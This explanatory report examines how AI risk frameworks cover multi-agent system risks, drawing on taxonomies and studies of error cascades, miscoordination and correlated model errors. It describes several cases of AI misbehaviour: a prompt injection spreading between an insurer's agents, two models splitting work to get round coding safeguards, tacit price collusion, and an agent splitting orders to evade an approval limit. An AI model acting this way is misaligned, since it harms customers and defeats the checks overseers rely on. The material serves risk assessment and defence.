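# How well AI risk-management frameworks cover the risks of multi-agent systems

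## What multi-agent systems are and what risk frameworks are for

A multi-agent system is a set of two or more AI agents that can affect what each other does or knows. A risk framework is any published set of principles, processes, threats, controls or legal duties that companies and governments use to manage the risks of AI. Most of these frameworks were written with one model or system in mind. Agents that work together can fail in ways that none of them would alone, so anyone responsible for them needs to know which of these failures a given framework covers.

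### Agents and the links between them

An agent is an AI system that plans, acts through tools, observes the result and repeats until a task is done. Most current agents are built around a large language model, which produces text in response to instructions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes two kinds of software around the model. The harness turns the model's output into actions, such as a search or a change to a file, and returns the outcome to the model as new input. The scaffold gives the model particular tools or a memory. A program that sends one prompt to a model and files the reply is not an agent, however capable the model, because it has no loop in which the outcome of one step can change the next.

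Agents form a multi-agent system when a channel connects them. The channel can be a message, a call from one program to another, or a folder that the agents can all read and write. Two running copies of the same agent, each working from its own text, count as two agents.

Suppose an insurer has one agent triage incoming claims and a second agent assess them. The triage agent reads a customer's email and sends the assessing agent a short paragraph reporting kitchen water damage of about $4,000 and a policy that "appears current." The assessing agent never sees the email, so it cannot tell whether "appears current" came from the policy record or from a guess, and the payout may depend on which it was. Reid and colleagues, who use the same pair of agents as an illustration, recommend a form with fixed fields for claim number, policy number, date, amount and documents, so that a missing item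 shows up as an empty field. The form makes it safer to rely on the triage agent, but the assessing agent still acts on whatever the triage agent entered. The assessing agent can also influence the triage agent. If it sends back claims that lack documents, and the triage agent keeps a record of the returns, the triage agent may start asking customers for more paperwork, even though nobody at the insurer decided that it should.

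The insurer could test each agent separately and be satisfied with both. The triage agent sorts claims correctly, and the assessing agent arrives at the right amount when given accurate summaries. But neither test covers the case where the assessing agent takes a vague summary at face value. More generally, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that safe agents do not guarantee "a safe collection of agents".

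### How common they are in 2026

Reid and colleagues consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that supply agents for their 2026 report. They found that, as of mid-2026, companies had many agents but rarely set out to connect them. Employees used agents for coding, research and scheduling, where a person or a program could check the output. Agents that dealt with customers had narrow tasks and strict rules. Some customer-facing systems included a routing agent that passed queries to a specialist agent, but often only one agent was active at a time, and the specialist received the whole original context, which left little room for misunderstanding. Coding was the exception, because coding tools start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel.

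Somewhat older data support the same conclusion. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 deployed systems between April and November 2025. Sixteen of the 20 teams used structured workflows instead of open-ended planning, and 68% of the surveyed systems ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. Only 8% mainly served other software, though systems that serve people may also contain several agents. Pan and colleagues warn against treating their numbers as fixed estimates of prevalence, and the data are now a year old.

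Even in coding, most work still involves a single agent. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can start subagents, which are helpers that each handle part of a task. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) gives a default limit of twenty subagents running at once, with nesting three layers deep, and also describes teams of agents that talk to each other. But *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) found that only 563 of 7,244 sessions with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, or 7.8%, ever started a subagent. Rounds that started any usually started exactly one, and nesting never went past one layer. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa et al., 2026) covers 28.5 million tool calls that GitHub's cloud agents made on public projects up to late September 2026. Routine categories such as file operations and shell commands account for 97.4% of them. The other 2.6%, about 740,000 calls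 across 636,000 sessions, includes delegation to subagents along with planning, memory and browsing. Delegation is therefore a small share of the calls, but these figures don't show how many sessions delegated.

Surveys of executives suggest faster change. KPMG, the audit and advisory firm, reported in September 2026 that 25% of the US organisations it surveyed were developing or implementing multi-agent systems, up from 6% in the previous two quarters. This is weaker evidence than it appears that such systems are no longer rare. The same page also describes the 25% as organisations that "have deployed" such systems, which is a different claim. The quarterly figures may not be comparable either. The first-quarter results from KPMG (2026) list firms "orchestrating" agents, at 9%, separately from the 6% developing multi-agent systems. The orchestrating group reached 18% in the second quarter,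 according to KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026), which drew on 204 leaders at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. If the two groups do not overlap, roughly 24% of these companies were already working with several connected agents in that quarter. KPMG seems to treat the groups as separate, since TechInformed reported that KPMG added 17% developing and 9% orchestrating to get 26% in its global survey. The September summary has no figure for orchestrating, so part of the rise from 6% to 25% may be firms moving from one answer to another.

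Some individual deployments are already large. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) reports that DBS Bank uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, with people responsible for the final analysis. Lorica cautions that most published results of this sort come from vendors or from the companies themselves. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger system, in which 1,000 agents used a shared database to reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

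How agents relate to each other matters as much as how many there are. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a defined request and reply, but struggle when they interact as long-lived peers with their own goals. Anthropic judged in August that true multi-agent systems, in the sense of systems made up of such peers, were "still in their infancy". By November, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) listed products that bring such peers together. A DoorDash tool lets several people's agents fill one group cart, and Slack lets agents from different suppliers into channels that a whole team uses.

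"Rare" still seems right for companies that deliberately connect agents as peers across departments. It no longer fits the simpler case of agents handing work to one another, which a sizeable minority of large companies say they are building or running. A company can also end up with a multi-agent system without planning one. Reid and colleagues point out that agents working for different employees may interact through a shared calendar or codebase, and that a customer may send an agent to a service designed for humans. If a claimant has a personal assistant agent file a claim, for example, the insurer's two agents are joined by a third that the insurer does not control.

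### Five kinds of framework

A process framework sets out the steps an organisation should follow to handle risk. ISO 31000, an international standard for all kinds of risk, is a typical example. Reid and colleagues' 2025 report describes its assessment phases as identification (what could happen?), analysis (what can we measure about its likelihood and impact?) and evaluation (is the risk acceptable, or does it need treatment?). The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is also a process framework. Users of such a framework have to answer its questions themselves, so an insurer that follows every step will still miss the vague handoff between its two agents unless someone involved thinks of it.

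Certifiable management standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, turn this kind of process into requirements that an outside auditor can check. The auditor looks for policies, assigned responsibilities, records and regular reviews. The resulting certificate is evidence about how the company manages AI, but much weaker evidence about how any particular pair of agents behaves.

Threat catalogues list attacks, and sometimes accidental failures, so that a security team can check its design against them without having to think of them all itself. One example is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. Control catalogues list measures, called controls, that a team can choose from, such as access limits, logs and approval steps. NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a long-established example. A control prevents a failure, limits its effects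 or supports other measures, as a good log supports an investigation.

Laws such as the EU's AI Act place duties on particular parties, and an authority can penalise those who neglect them. Legislators often specify the required result but leave the method to technical standards, so a legal duty can exist for some time before anyone knows exactly how to fulfil it in an unfamiliar kind of system.

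These differences affect what one can fairly expect of each document. It is unfair to fault a process framework merely for not listing attacks, but an insurer that uses only a process framework still lacks such a list.

### The unit of analysis

Each framework also has a unit of analysis, the thing its user has to assess, which may be a model, a system, an organisation or a population of agents. For the insurer, the model is the language model its agents run on, and the organisation is the insurer itself, with its staff and procedures. The population includes the agents of rival insurers, repairers and claimants, many of which may run on the same model and so tend to make the same mistakes.

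"System" is the troublesome term because the assessor has to choose its boundary. An assessor who draws it around both agents will examine the handoff between them. If the insurer bought the agents from two suppliers and keeps a separate file on each, the handoff may appear in neither file, even though each assessment is complete by its own standard. Reid and colleagues argue for the wider boundary because multi-agent failures "do not decompose across individual agents". An outcome that arises from an exchange between agents may not be traceable to a single faulty agent.

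The wording of a law can imply a narrower unit than the whole multi-agent system, as the EU's AI Act shows. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, which includes interpreting its output correctly and overriding it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) contrasts the case behind this duty, in which one system presents one result to a human reviewer, with a chain of delegating agents whose intermediate outputs no human sees individually. The insurer's reviewer might approve a proposed payment without learning that the policy check was a guess. The duty still applies to the chain, but it is unclear what the reviewer must be able to see for the oversight to count as effective.

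### Coverage and four kinds of gap

Coverage is the extent to which a framework names a risk and sets out what to do about it. A framework may fall short in four ways, and a single coverage score can hide which ones apply. The insurer's handoff can illustrate all four.

The framework may not name the risk. If it lists inaccurate outputs and data leaks but doesn't mention one agent misreading another, the insurer has to discover that problem without the framework's help. Careful readers may disagree about whether a broad entry such as "inaccurate outputs" already includes the misreading.

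A framework may name the risk without providing a control. An instruction to "consider interactions between agents" alerts the insurer to the risk but doesn't specify anything for its engineers to build. The fixed form is a usable control, especially if the assessing agent must stop and ask whenever a required field is empty.

A framework may also recommend a control that has no owner able to apply it. The insurer can impose the form on its own two agents now, but establishing who is responsible for a claimant's agent may require a system of agent identities that no single insurer can create. An insurer without access to such a system cannot follow advice to verify the identity of outside agents, even though the advice is sound.

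Finally, the control may be hard to test. The insurer can check the rule about empty fields by feeding in claims with missing dates and counting how often the assessing agent stops. It can't test a requirement to "maintain meaningful oversight" of the pair this way until someone specifies what the reviewer must see and which errors the reviewer should catch. Better drafting would help, but methods for testing agents are also immature. Three-quarters of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed evaluated their agents without a benchmark (a set of tasks with known right answers), relying instead on user feedback and comparisons between versions.

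## Listing the risks that come from interaction

To find out what a framework leaves out, an assessor needs a list of risks to compare it with. Researchers have published several such lists for multi-agent systems, based on different starting points such as game theory, the problems a company faces when running its own agents, or a survey of earlier lists. The lists therefore differ, so a framework can appear to cover one thoroughly and another hardly at all.

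### Failures sorted by what the agents want

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a widely cited report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts failures by whether the agents have the same goals and whether cooperation between them is desirable.

Miscoordination is a failure to act together despite a shared goal. Hammond and colleagues illustrate it with two language models trained on different driving conventions. One followed the US convention of pulling right for an emergency vehicle, and the other followed the Indian convention of pulling left. Both were trying to clear the road, but they failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes. Models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

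Conflict is broader here than in everyday use. It covers any case where agents with partly different goals could have made at least one of them better off without making any of the others worse off, but didn't. Agents that fish a shared lake until the stock collapses are in conflict in this sense, even if none of them acts directly against another.

Collusion is cooperation where people want competition. German petrol stations began widely adopting pricing algorithms in 2017, and adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. Hammond and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the algorithms had learned to collude.

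Better models may reduce some of these risks more than others. Agents that communicate well should miscoordinate less. But conflict and collusion arise from the agents' incentives, and more capable agents may make them worse.

The three categories assume that agents pursue their goals competently. Hammond and colleagues cover incompetence and vulnerability under seven risk factors, mechanisms that can lead to the failures above.

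An information asymmetry exists when one agent knows something relevant that another does not. The insurer's assessing agent is at this disadvantage when it reads "appears current" without seeing the policy record. Network effects come from the pattern of connections between agents, which can turn a small change in one agent into a large change in the group. In one experiment, a model repeatedly rewrote news articles in different styles. By the eighth rewrite, the share of factual questions it could answer correctly from the text had fallen from about 96% to under 60%. Network effects also include monoculture, in which many agents built on one model fail together.

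Selection pressures are forces in training and in the market that favour some behaviours over others. If developers keep the agents that beat their rivals, they may end up with aggressive or deceptive ones. Destabilising dynamics arise when agents keep reacting to each other. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Trading algorithms contributed to the fall, although later studies concluded that they did not cause it.

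An agent that cannot bind itself to a promise may not be trusted enough to find partners, but a binding promise may also leave an agent unable to back down. The Soviet Union's "Dead Hand" system, meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if the leadership was incapacitated, shows the danger of a commitment that is hard to reverse.

Emergent agency means that a group has an ability or goal that none of its members has. Separate tools for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and synthesising chemicals might together be able to design a dangerous compound. Hammond and colleagues call this category speculative, and it is the only one for which they offer no case study. Multi-agent security covers attacks that having several agents makes possible. In one test, researchers split the job of writing vulnerable code between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker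 model with few. Each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, but together they succeeded 43% of the time.

The ten headings make an awkward checklist. Hammond and colleagues say that the seven risk factors are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. The factors also mix conditions that only make failure more likely, such as information asymmetries, with failures themselves, such as a successful attack by a group of agents. An assessor who scores all ten headings separately will count some things twice. The driving experiment, for example, appears under both miscoordination and information asymmetries.

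### Six failures inside one organisation

Reid and colleagues wrote their 2025 report for organisations that control every agent they connect. They left out attackers and open markets, and focused on agents that fail because they are unreliable, with less attention to deception. Within that scope, they selected six failure modes and invented an example of each.

In a cascading reliability failure, one agent makes an error and others build on it. For example, a forecasting agent misreads a chart, and a factory buys materials for ten times as many units as it needs. In a communication failure, one agent misunderstands another's message. For example, an agent managing a power grid reports that a substation is "stable," meaning out of immediate danger but still fragile. The agent that writes public announcements takes this to mean "fixed" and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in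 demand causes a second blackout.

Monoculture collapse and conformity bias both make agreement among agents more reassuring than it should be. Agents in a monoculture share a weakness from the start. For example, five fraud-detection agents built on the same model all miss the same new scheme, and their agreement makes the transactions look safe. Conformity bias arises when agents influence each other. If one agent on a panel planning a product launch pushes for social media, the others go along, and the panel drops trade shows from the plan. Using different models may help with a monoculture, though models from different developers often share training data. It would help less with conformity bias, where the panel needs a member whose job is to object.

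Deficient theory of mind means an agent acts on wrong assumptions about what other agents know or will do. In the example, a retailer's sales agent predicts a 300% surge in demand for old game consoles. The inventory agent orders huge quantities on the assumption that prices will not change, but the pricing agent raises them by 250%, leaving the warehouse full of consoles that nobody wants at that price. In mixed motive dynamics, agents with different targets work against each other. An agent responsible for keeping products in stock places large orders. A second agent, responsible for cash flow, starts requiring approval for anything above $10,000, so the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999.

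Reid and colleagues also match these failures to common arrangements of agents. A lone agent is exposed only to cascading reliability failures. All six failures can occur, to different degrees, when agents work under a central coordinator, collaborate as equals or have separate standing tasks. An assessor of a multi-agent system can use this information to prioritise the failures, but not to rule any out. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues extend the analysis to agents that belong to different organisations and to agents on the open internet, and again describe their list as selective.

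### The entry in the MIT AI Risk Repository

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* presents a database of more than 1,700 risks extracted from 74 existing frameworks and classifications. It divides them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Subdomain 7.6, "Multi-agent risks," covers risks from the agents' incentives, which can lead to conflict or collusion, and risks from the structure of the system. The structural risks include cascading failures, selection pressures, security weaknesses that arise from connecting the agents, and too little shared information or trust between them.

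This wording is close to that of Hammond and colleagues, so the similarity between the two lists probably does not independently confirm either. However, the entry does not mention miscoordination by name or cover monoculture specifically. For more detail, an assessor can consult the individual risks in the database, which include quotations and page numbers from their sources.

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the fourth version of the repository added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories. But the initiative builds the repository from published lists, so it won't include a risk that nobody has written about.

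### A test for what belongs on the list

Authors define the scope of multi-agent risk differently. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) includes risks "entirely absent when agents operate individually", as well as others. Hammond and colleagues exclude any risk that could arise "in essentially the same way" with a single AI system, but this still allows for risks that become much worse or take a different form when there are several systems.

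To apply this idea, an assessor can ask whether each candidate risk remains when each agent runs alone, and whether the failure can be traced to one faulty agent. The risk belongs on the list if both answers are no. Two yes answers suggest that it belongs with single-agent risks, unless the interaction adds something that deserves its own entry.

The test removes some items from lists that are otherwise about interaction. For example, *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists over-adherence to initial instructions, in which agents follow outdated orders when they should ask for clarification. The test removes this item because an agent working alone can fail in the same way.

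When applying the test, the assessor has to describe the failure at the right level, which for monoculture is the group. The company was relying on five independent fraud checks, but it effectively had one, because all five agents would miss the same new scheme. Inspecting one agent won't reveal that loss of independence. A careless assessor would note only that each agent would miss the scheme on its own, and would wrongly strike monoculture from the list.

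**An error passed down a chain.** In the full version of the chart example, the forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" as "105K units." The procurement agent then places rush orders for materials, the planning agent books overtime, and the logistics agent reserves a fleet of trucks. The fault is easy to trace, and the forecasting agent would have made it on its own. A single agent doing all four jobs might also have misread the chart and ordered too much, so it is unclear whether the risk comes from interaction. The news-rewriting experiment raises the same doubt, because one model did all the rewriting.

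The chain adds a risk because three agents act on a number whose source they never see. A single agent could go back to the chart if the order looked odd, but the procurement agent has only the forecast. The misreading is therefore a single-agent risk, while the unchecked acceptance belongs on the multi-agent list. Listing them separately is useful because they need different controls. Better chart reading would prevent this mistake, whereas a rule that holds any order far above the usual volume would limit the damage from many kinds of mistake.

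**A malicious instruction passed between agents.** Suppose a claimant hides a line in an email telling the insurer's agents to approve the claim. If the triage agent follows it, this is a prompt injection, a familiar attack in which a single agent treats data as a command. But the triage agent may also copy the line into its summary, which goes to the assessing agent. The attacker could not have reached the assessing agent directly, because it never reads customers' emails, and it normally relies on what the triage agent sends. Hammond and colleagues describe attacks in which each compromised agent forwards the instruction to others, much as a computer worm spreads. Here too, the initial injection is a single-agent risk, but its spread belongs on the list of interaction risks.

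To answer the question about tracing, the assessor should ask whether one faulty agent exists, even if the company's records would not identify it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka et al., 2025) reports that most current deployments let agents use the credentials of a person or an existing service account. When these agents delegate to each other, it can be impossible to tell which one did what. If the answer depended on the records, poor record-keeping would cause ordinary single-agent faults to be classified as multi-agent risks.

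**Pricing agents can raise prices while following their orders.** Two shops each tell an agent to maximise profit. Each agent learns that the other matches every price cut, so both stop cutting and prices rise. "Alone" should mean an agent whose rivals do not react to it, rather than a shop without competitors, since a monopolist can charge high prices too. An agent whose rivals do not react gains by undercutting them, so the high price does not last. Neither agent is faulty, because both did what their owners asked. This case passes the test more clearly than the other two.

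Collusion between shops' agents is hard to list as a risk because the shops may not regard it as a failure. They earn more, and their customers pay for it. In simulations by Huang and colleagues, seller agents could drift into keeping prices high without any explicit channel for agreeing to do so, and telling them not to collude was often not enough to prevent it. A framework could also mistake cooperation for collusion, because plenty of cooperation between companies' agents is harmless or useful. *Institutional AI* (2026) summarises work by Idowu and colleagues, who call the difficulty of separating harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation the "boundary problem." An entry for collusion should therefore specify who is harmed. If it only lists "agents fail to meet their objectives," a framework could satisfy it without protecting customers.

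### Where the lists agree and differ

The table compares the three main lists, using the 2025 report for Reid and colleagues and subdomain 7.6 for the MIT repository.

| Risk | Hammond and colleagues | Reid and colleagues | MIT AI Risk Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a shared goal misunderstand each other | Miscoordination | Communication failures; deficient theory of mind | Only as a lack of shared information |
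| Errors spread | Network effects | Cascading reliability failures | Cascading failures |
| Agents share a blind spot | Part of network effects | Monoculture collapse | Not named |
| Agents talk each other into an error | No separate heading | Conformity bias | Not named |
| Goals pull agents apart | Conflict | Mixed motive dynamics | Conflict |
| Agents cooperate against others | Collusion | Mentioned under mixed motive dynamics | Collusion |
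| Attacks exploit the connections | Multi-agent security | Outside the six | New security vulnerabilities |
| Agents' reactions run out of control | Destabilising dynamics | Background condition, outside the six | Not named |

All three lists include spreading errors and clashing goals. Many of the differences between the lists come from their scope. Reid and colleagues say little about attacks because they assume a trusted network, and they can distinguish several kinds of misunderstanding because they look closely at agents working for one employer.

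The lists sometimes use the same term for different failures. Hammond and colleagues use "miscoordination" only for agents that have essentially the same goal. Reid and colleagues also use it for agents with separate targets, which Hammond and colleagues would class as conflict. An assessor who combines the lists has to match entries by definition, because matching them by heading would put different failures in the same row.

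### How the choice of list changes the result

Security specialists usually begin with a threat model, a statement of what needs protection, who might attack it and what the attackers can do. This works well for finding risks such as stolen credentials, but poorly for finding problems like the insurer's vague "appears current," which involves no attacker. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues try to widen the field to include coordination failures and the people around the agents, but their subject is still security, and a list of this kind can easily omit a harmless-looking misunderstanding between two honest agents.

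Huang and colleagues' list of 15 risks has the opposite gap. It includes sellers keeping prices high, majorities overriding a better-informed minority, agents deferring to a supposed authority, and messages changing meaning as they pass along a chain. Most of these risks have close parallels in human markets and committees. The list omits stolen credentials, although a thief who obtained the triage agent's login could feed the assessing agent false summaries until someone noticed.

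Lists based on records of real runs cover yet another set of risks. The MAST taxonomy, which *Institutional AI* also summarises, accompanies a collection of more than 1,600 annotated records from seven multi-agent software systems. Its fourteen failure modes concern how people specify and design the system, how agents fail to coordinate, and how they check the work and decide to stop. Such records are good evidence of what goes wrong when agents work on a set task, but they are less likely to show competing companies' agents colluding in a market.

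The mix of risks on a list can determine a framework's score. A framework that covers every attack but no harm that arises without an attacker would score 83% on a list of twelve risks if ten were attacks, and 17% if only two were. Both scores would be correct, but they mean little unless the assessor also reports the two kinds of risk separately.

Coverage results also depend on how finely a list divides its risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to rate about 1,000 AI governance documents, most of them US government proposals, against its 24 subdomains. Multi-agent risks were among the five subdomains covered by the fewest documents, and security vulnerabilities were among the five covered by the most. An attack that spreads between agents could reasonably fit either subdomain, so a document may be counted as covering security without accounting for agents passing instructions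 to each other. The initiative cautions that the model tended to find coverage too readily in documents that used governance language, and that the results show broad patterns at best. Because the list has only one entry for multi-agent risks, the results also don't show whether the few documents that cover them deal with collusion, cascading failures or something else.

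## Weighing the risks by the evidence

A list of risks gives each one a single line, whether the evidence for it is measurements of hundreds of models or an example invented to explain the idea. An assessor who counts the risks equally will mark a framework down as much for omitting a speculative risk as for omitting one that researchers have measured many times. The type of evidence also matters, because an experiment can show that a failure happens without showing how often it happens in ordinary work, while a count of failures in ordinary work can leave their cause unclear.

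### Miscoordination

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the main count of failures between agents. Its MAST taxonomy groups failures into poor system design, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of results.

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes an older figure for misalignment, 37% of failures, which came from a little over 200 records. In the larger collection of 1,642 records, the share is about 32%. Both figures are shares of failures, and one run can contain several, so they don't mean that a third of all runs fail because agents misunderstand each other. The misalignment category also includes drifting away from the task, which an agent can do on its own. But some of the failures that Cemri and colleagues classify as checking failures may involve one agent trusting another too much. The true share due to interaction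 could therefore be higher or lower than 32%.

The records are also becoming dated, because they come from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. Later studies have more often reused the categories than repeated the count. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) applies them to runs of two newer open models, GPT-oss-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) matches them to single cases from a forecasting experiment, including one in which agents criticised each other's forecasts until a minority view disappeared. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a new taxonomy, but it draws only on discussions that ended in a wrong answer. Such a sample is suitable for studying how a misunderstanding develops, but it can't show how often similar misunderstandings do no harm.

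A count of failures also doesn't compare teams with a single agent doing the same job. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) make that comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Lone agents and teams had the same tools and computing budget. On financial analysis, teams with a central coordinator scored 63% on average, compared with 35% for a lone agent. On PlanCraft, a planning test based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a lone agent, by 39% to 70%.

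One PlanCraft task was to make a stone wall. A lone agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. In a team, one agent handled the recipe, a second checked an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third did the crafting. Their messages used up much of the budget. The loss on PlanCraft therefore reflects both misunderstanding and the budget spent on messages, and it might shrink if a company paid for more computing. The driving experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe isolates misunderstanding much better, but the researchers had trained the agents on conflicting conventions beforehand.

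### Errors that spread

Simple arithmetic makes long chains of agents look fragile. Suppose a job passes through ten handoffs, each handoff goes right 95% of the time, and a single uncorrected error spoils the result. The chain then succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If a check at every handoff catches and repairs half of the errors, each handoff goes right 97.5% of the time and the chain succeeds about 78% of the time.

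Both results assume that errors at different steps are independent. For a chain, this assumption probably overstates the risk of failure. If the same 5% of jobs were difficult for every agent, the errors would be concentrated in those jobs and the other 95% would be completed correctly. There is some evidence on whether checks catch half of the errors.

In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) built a chain of three agents to answer multiple-choice questions. A planner proposed an answer, an executor saw the proposal and solved the question, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak tested eight combinations of GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 2.5 Pro in these roles, and compared each stage's output with the known answer. Planner error rates ranged from under 1% (Gemini on programming questions) to 40% (GPT-4o on general exam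 questions).

As executor, Claude repaired a wrong plan in 10.0% of cases, GPT-4o in 2.3% and Gemini in 1.3%. These percentages appear to be of all cases, including the many in which the plan was already right. Based on the number of wrong plans each executor probably received, Claude seems to have repaired about half of them and the other two models roughly a tenth. Claude may have had the easier job, since it was the only model other than GPT-4o itself that had to execute GPT-4o's plans. Catching a tenth of the errors would raise the ten-step chain's success rate only from 60% to about 63%. Executors and critics also changed some correct answers to wrong ones, though in fewer than 2% of cases.

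Barrak traces most of the unrepaired failures to the planner, but the method favours this result because it attributes each failure to the earliest stage whose error survives. If a question is so hard that all three agents would get it wrong separately, the method attributes the failure to the planner even though its plan didn't mislead the other agents. In Barrak's largest improvement, structured handoffs raised the accuracy of three Claude agents on programming questions from 61% to 98%. But Claude's plans on those questions were already right about 96% of the time, so the later agents had few errors to catch and most of the improvement must have another source.

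In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how an error spreads through multi-agent systems built with six popular software kits. They gave the first agent in each system a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. In five of the six systems, including some that had an agent assigned to review the work, every agent ended up relying on the notice. How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In two systems where a coordinator directs several workers, an error planted in the coordinator reached all the agents, while an error planted in a worker reached only 10% of them in one system and 16% in the other.

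Repetition helps explain how quickly errors spread. In the model Xie and colleagues use, an agent is more likely to accept an error when more agents repeat it. If three agents pass the same error to a fourth, and each message has an independent 40% chance of being believed, the fourth agent accepts it with probability 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%.

This is good evidence that once agents accept an error, it can spread through a whole system. But we can infer little from it about how often that happens by accident, because Xie and colleagues put the notice in the agent's standing instructions, which agents are supposed to follow. An ordinary mistake by a worker agent is probably closer to the 10% and 16% cases.

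Kim, Gu and colleagues report that errors were "amplified" 17.2 times in teams of independent agents and 4.4 times in teams with a central coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the text in the run records. The rate of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. The independent agents never exchanged messages, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them, so the 17.2 figure cannot measure errors passing from one agent to another.

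### Shared errors and majority votes

A company can also ask several agents the same question and take the majority answer. Suppose three agents answer yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, exactly two are wrong in 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6% of cases and all three in 0.2³ = 0.8%, so the majority is wrong about 10% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and the two extra agents don't improve accuracy. If they always answer alike on 40% of the questions and answer the rest independently, the majority is wrong about 14% of the time.

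The errors of real models are far from independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Among 71 of them, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The risk of shared errors may therefore grow as models improve.

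Some of the agreement may come from the questions, because a tempting wrong answer tempts everyone. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tried to separate this from the rest. Nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences related to each other, for example whether one followed from the other. Kohli then used a standard formula to estimate how many independent votes the panel was worth:

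effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72% of the items, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates should have reached about 94%. Differences in item difficulty explained only a small part of the gap. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

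The best single judge did about as well as the panel on this dataset and better on two others. But the panel beat its average member, which was right about 67.5% of the time. A vote therefore still helps a company that doesn't know which model is best for its task. People are not fully independent either. On the same measure, Kohli's human annotators scored 5.8 on this dataset and lower on the other two.

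Results in other subjects are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select the correct answer.

The problem persists in newer models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and focused on questions that all of them got wrong. Voting among the models cannot produce a correct answer to these questions. All 67 failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the share predicted from correlations between pairs of models. A company that compares its agents only in pairs could therefore underestimate how often they all fail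 together. However, the 5.2% is only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key or the marking would look the same as a failure shared by every model. Chen had already found and corrected one marking program that misread some models' answers.

The obvious remedy for shared errors is to combine models from different developers, but this seems to help less than one would hope. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) compared pairs of open-weight models, which anyone can download, as checkers of true and false claims, estimating each model's judgement from its internal activity. Choosing the two models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' judgements, that share rose slightly,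 from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The chance that two checkers both accept a false claim depends on their accuracy as well as on the correlation between their errors. If each accepts a false claim with probability p, and their errors have correlation r, both accept it with probability p² + r × p(1 − p). With p at 20%, reducing r from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers this probability from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping r at 0.36 and reducing p to 15% lowers it to 6.8%. A framework that recommends "diverse models" without addressing their accuracy therefore targets only correlation, which has the smaller effect in this example.

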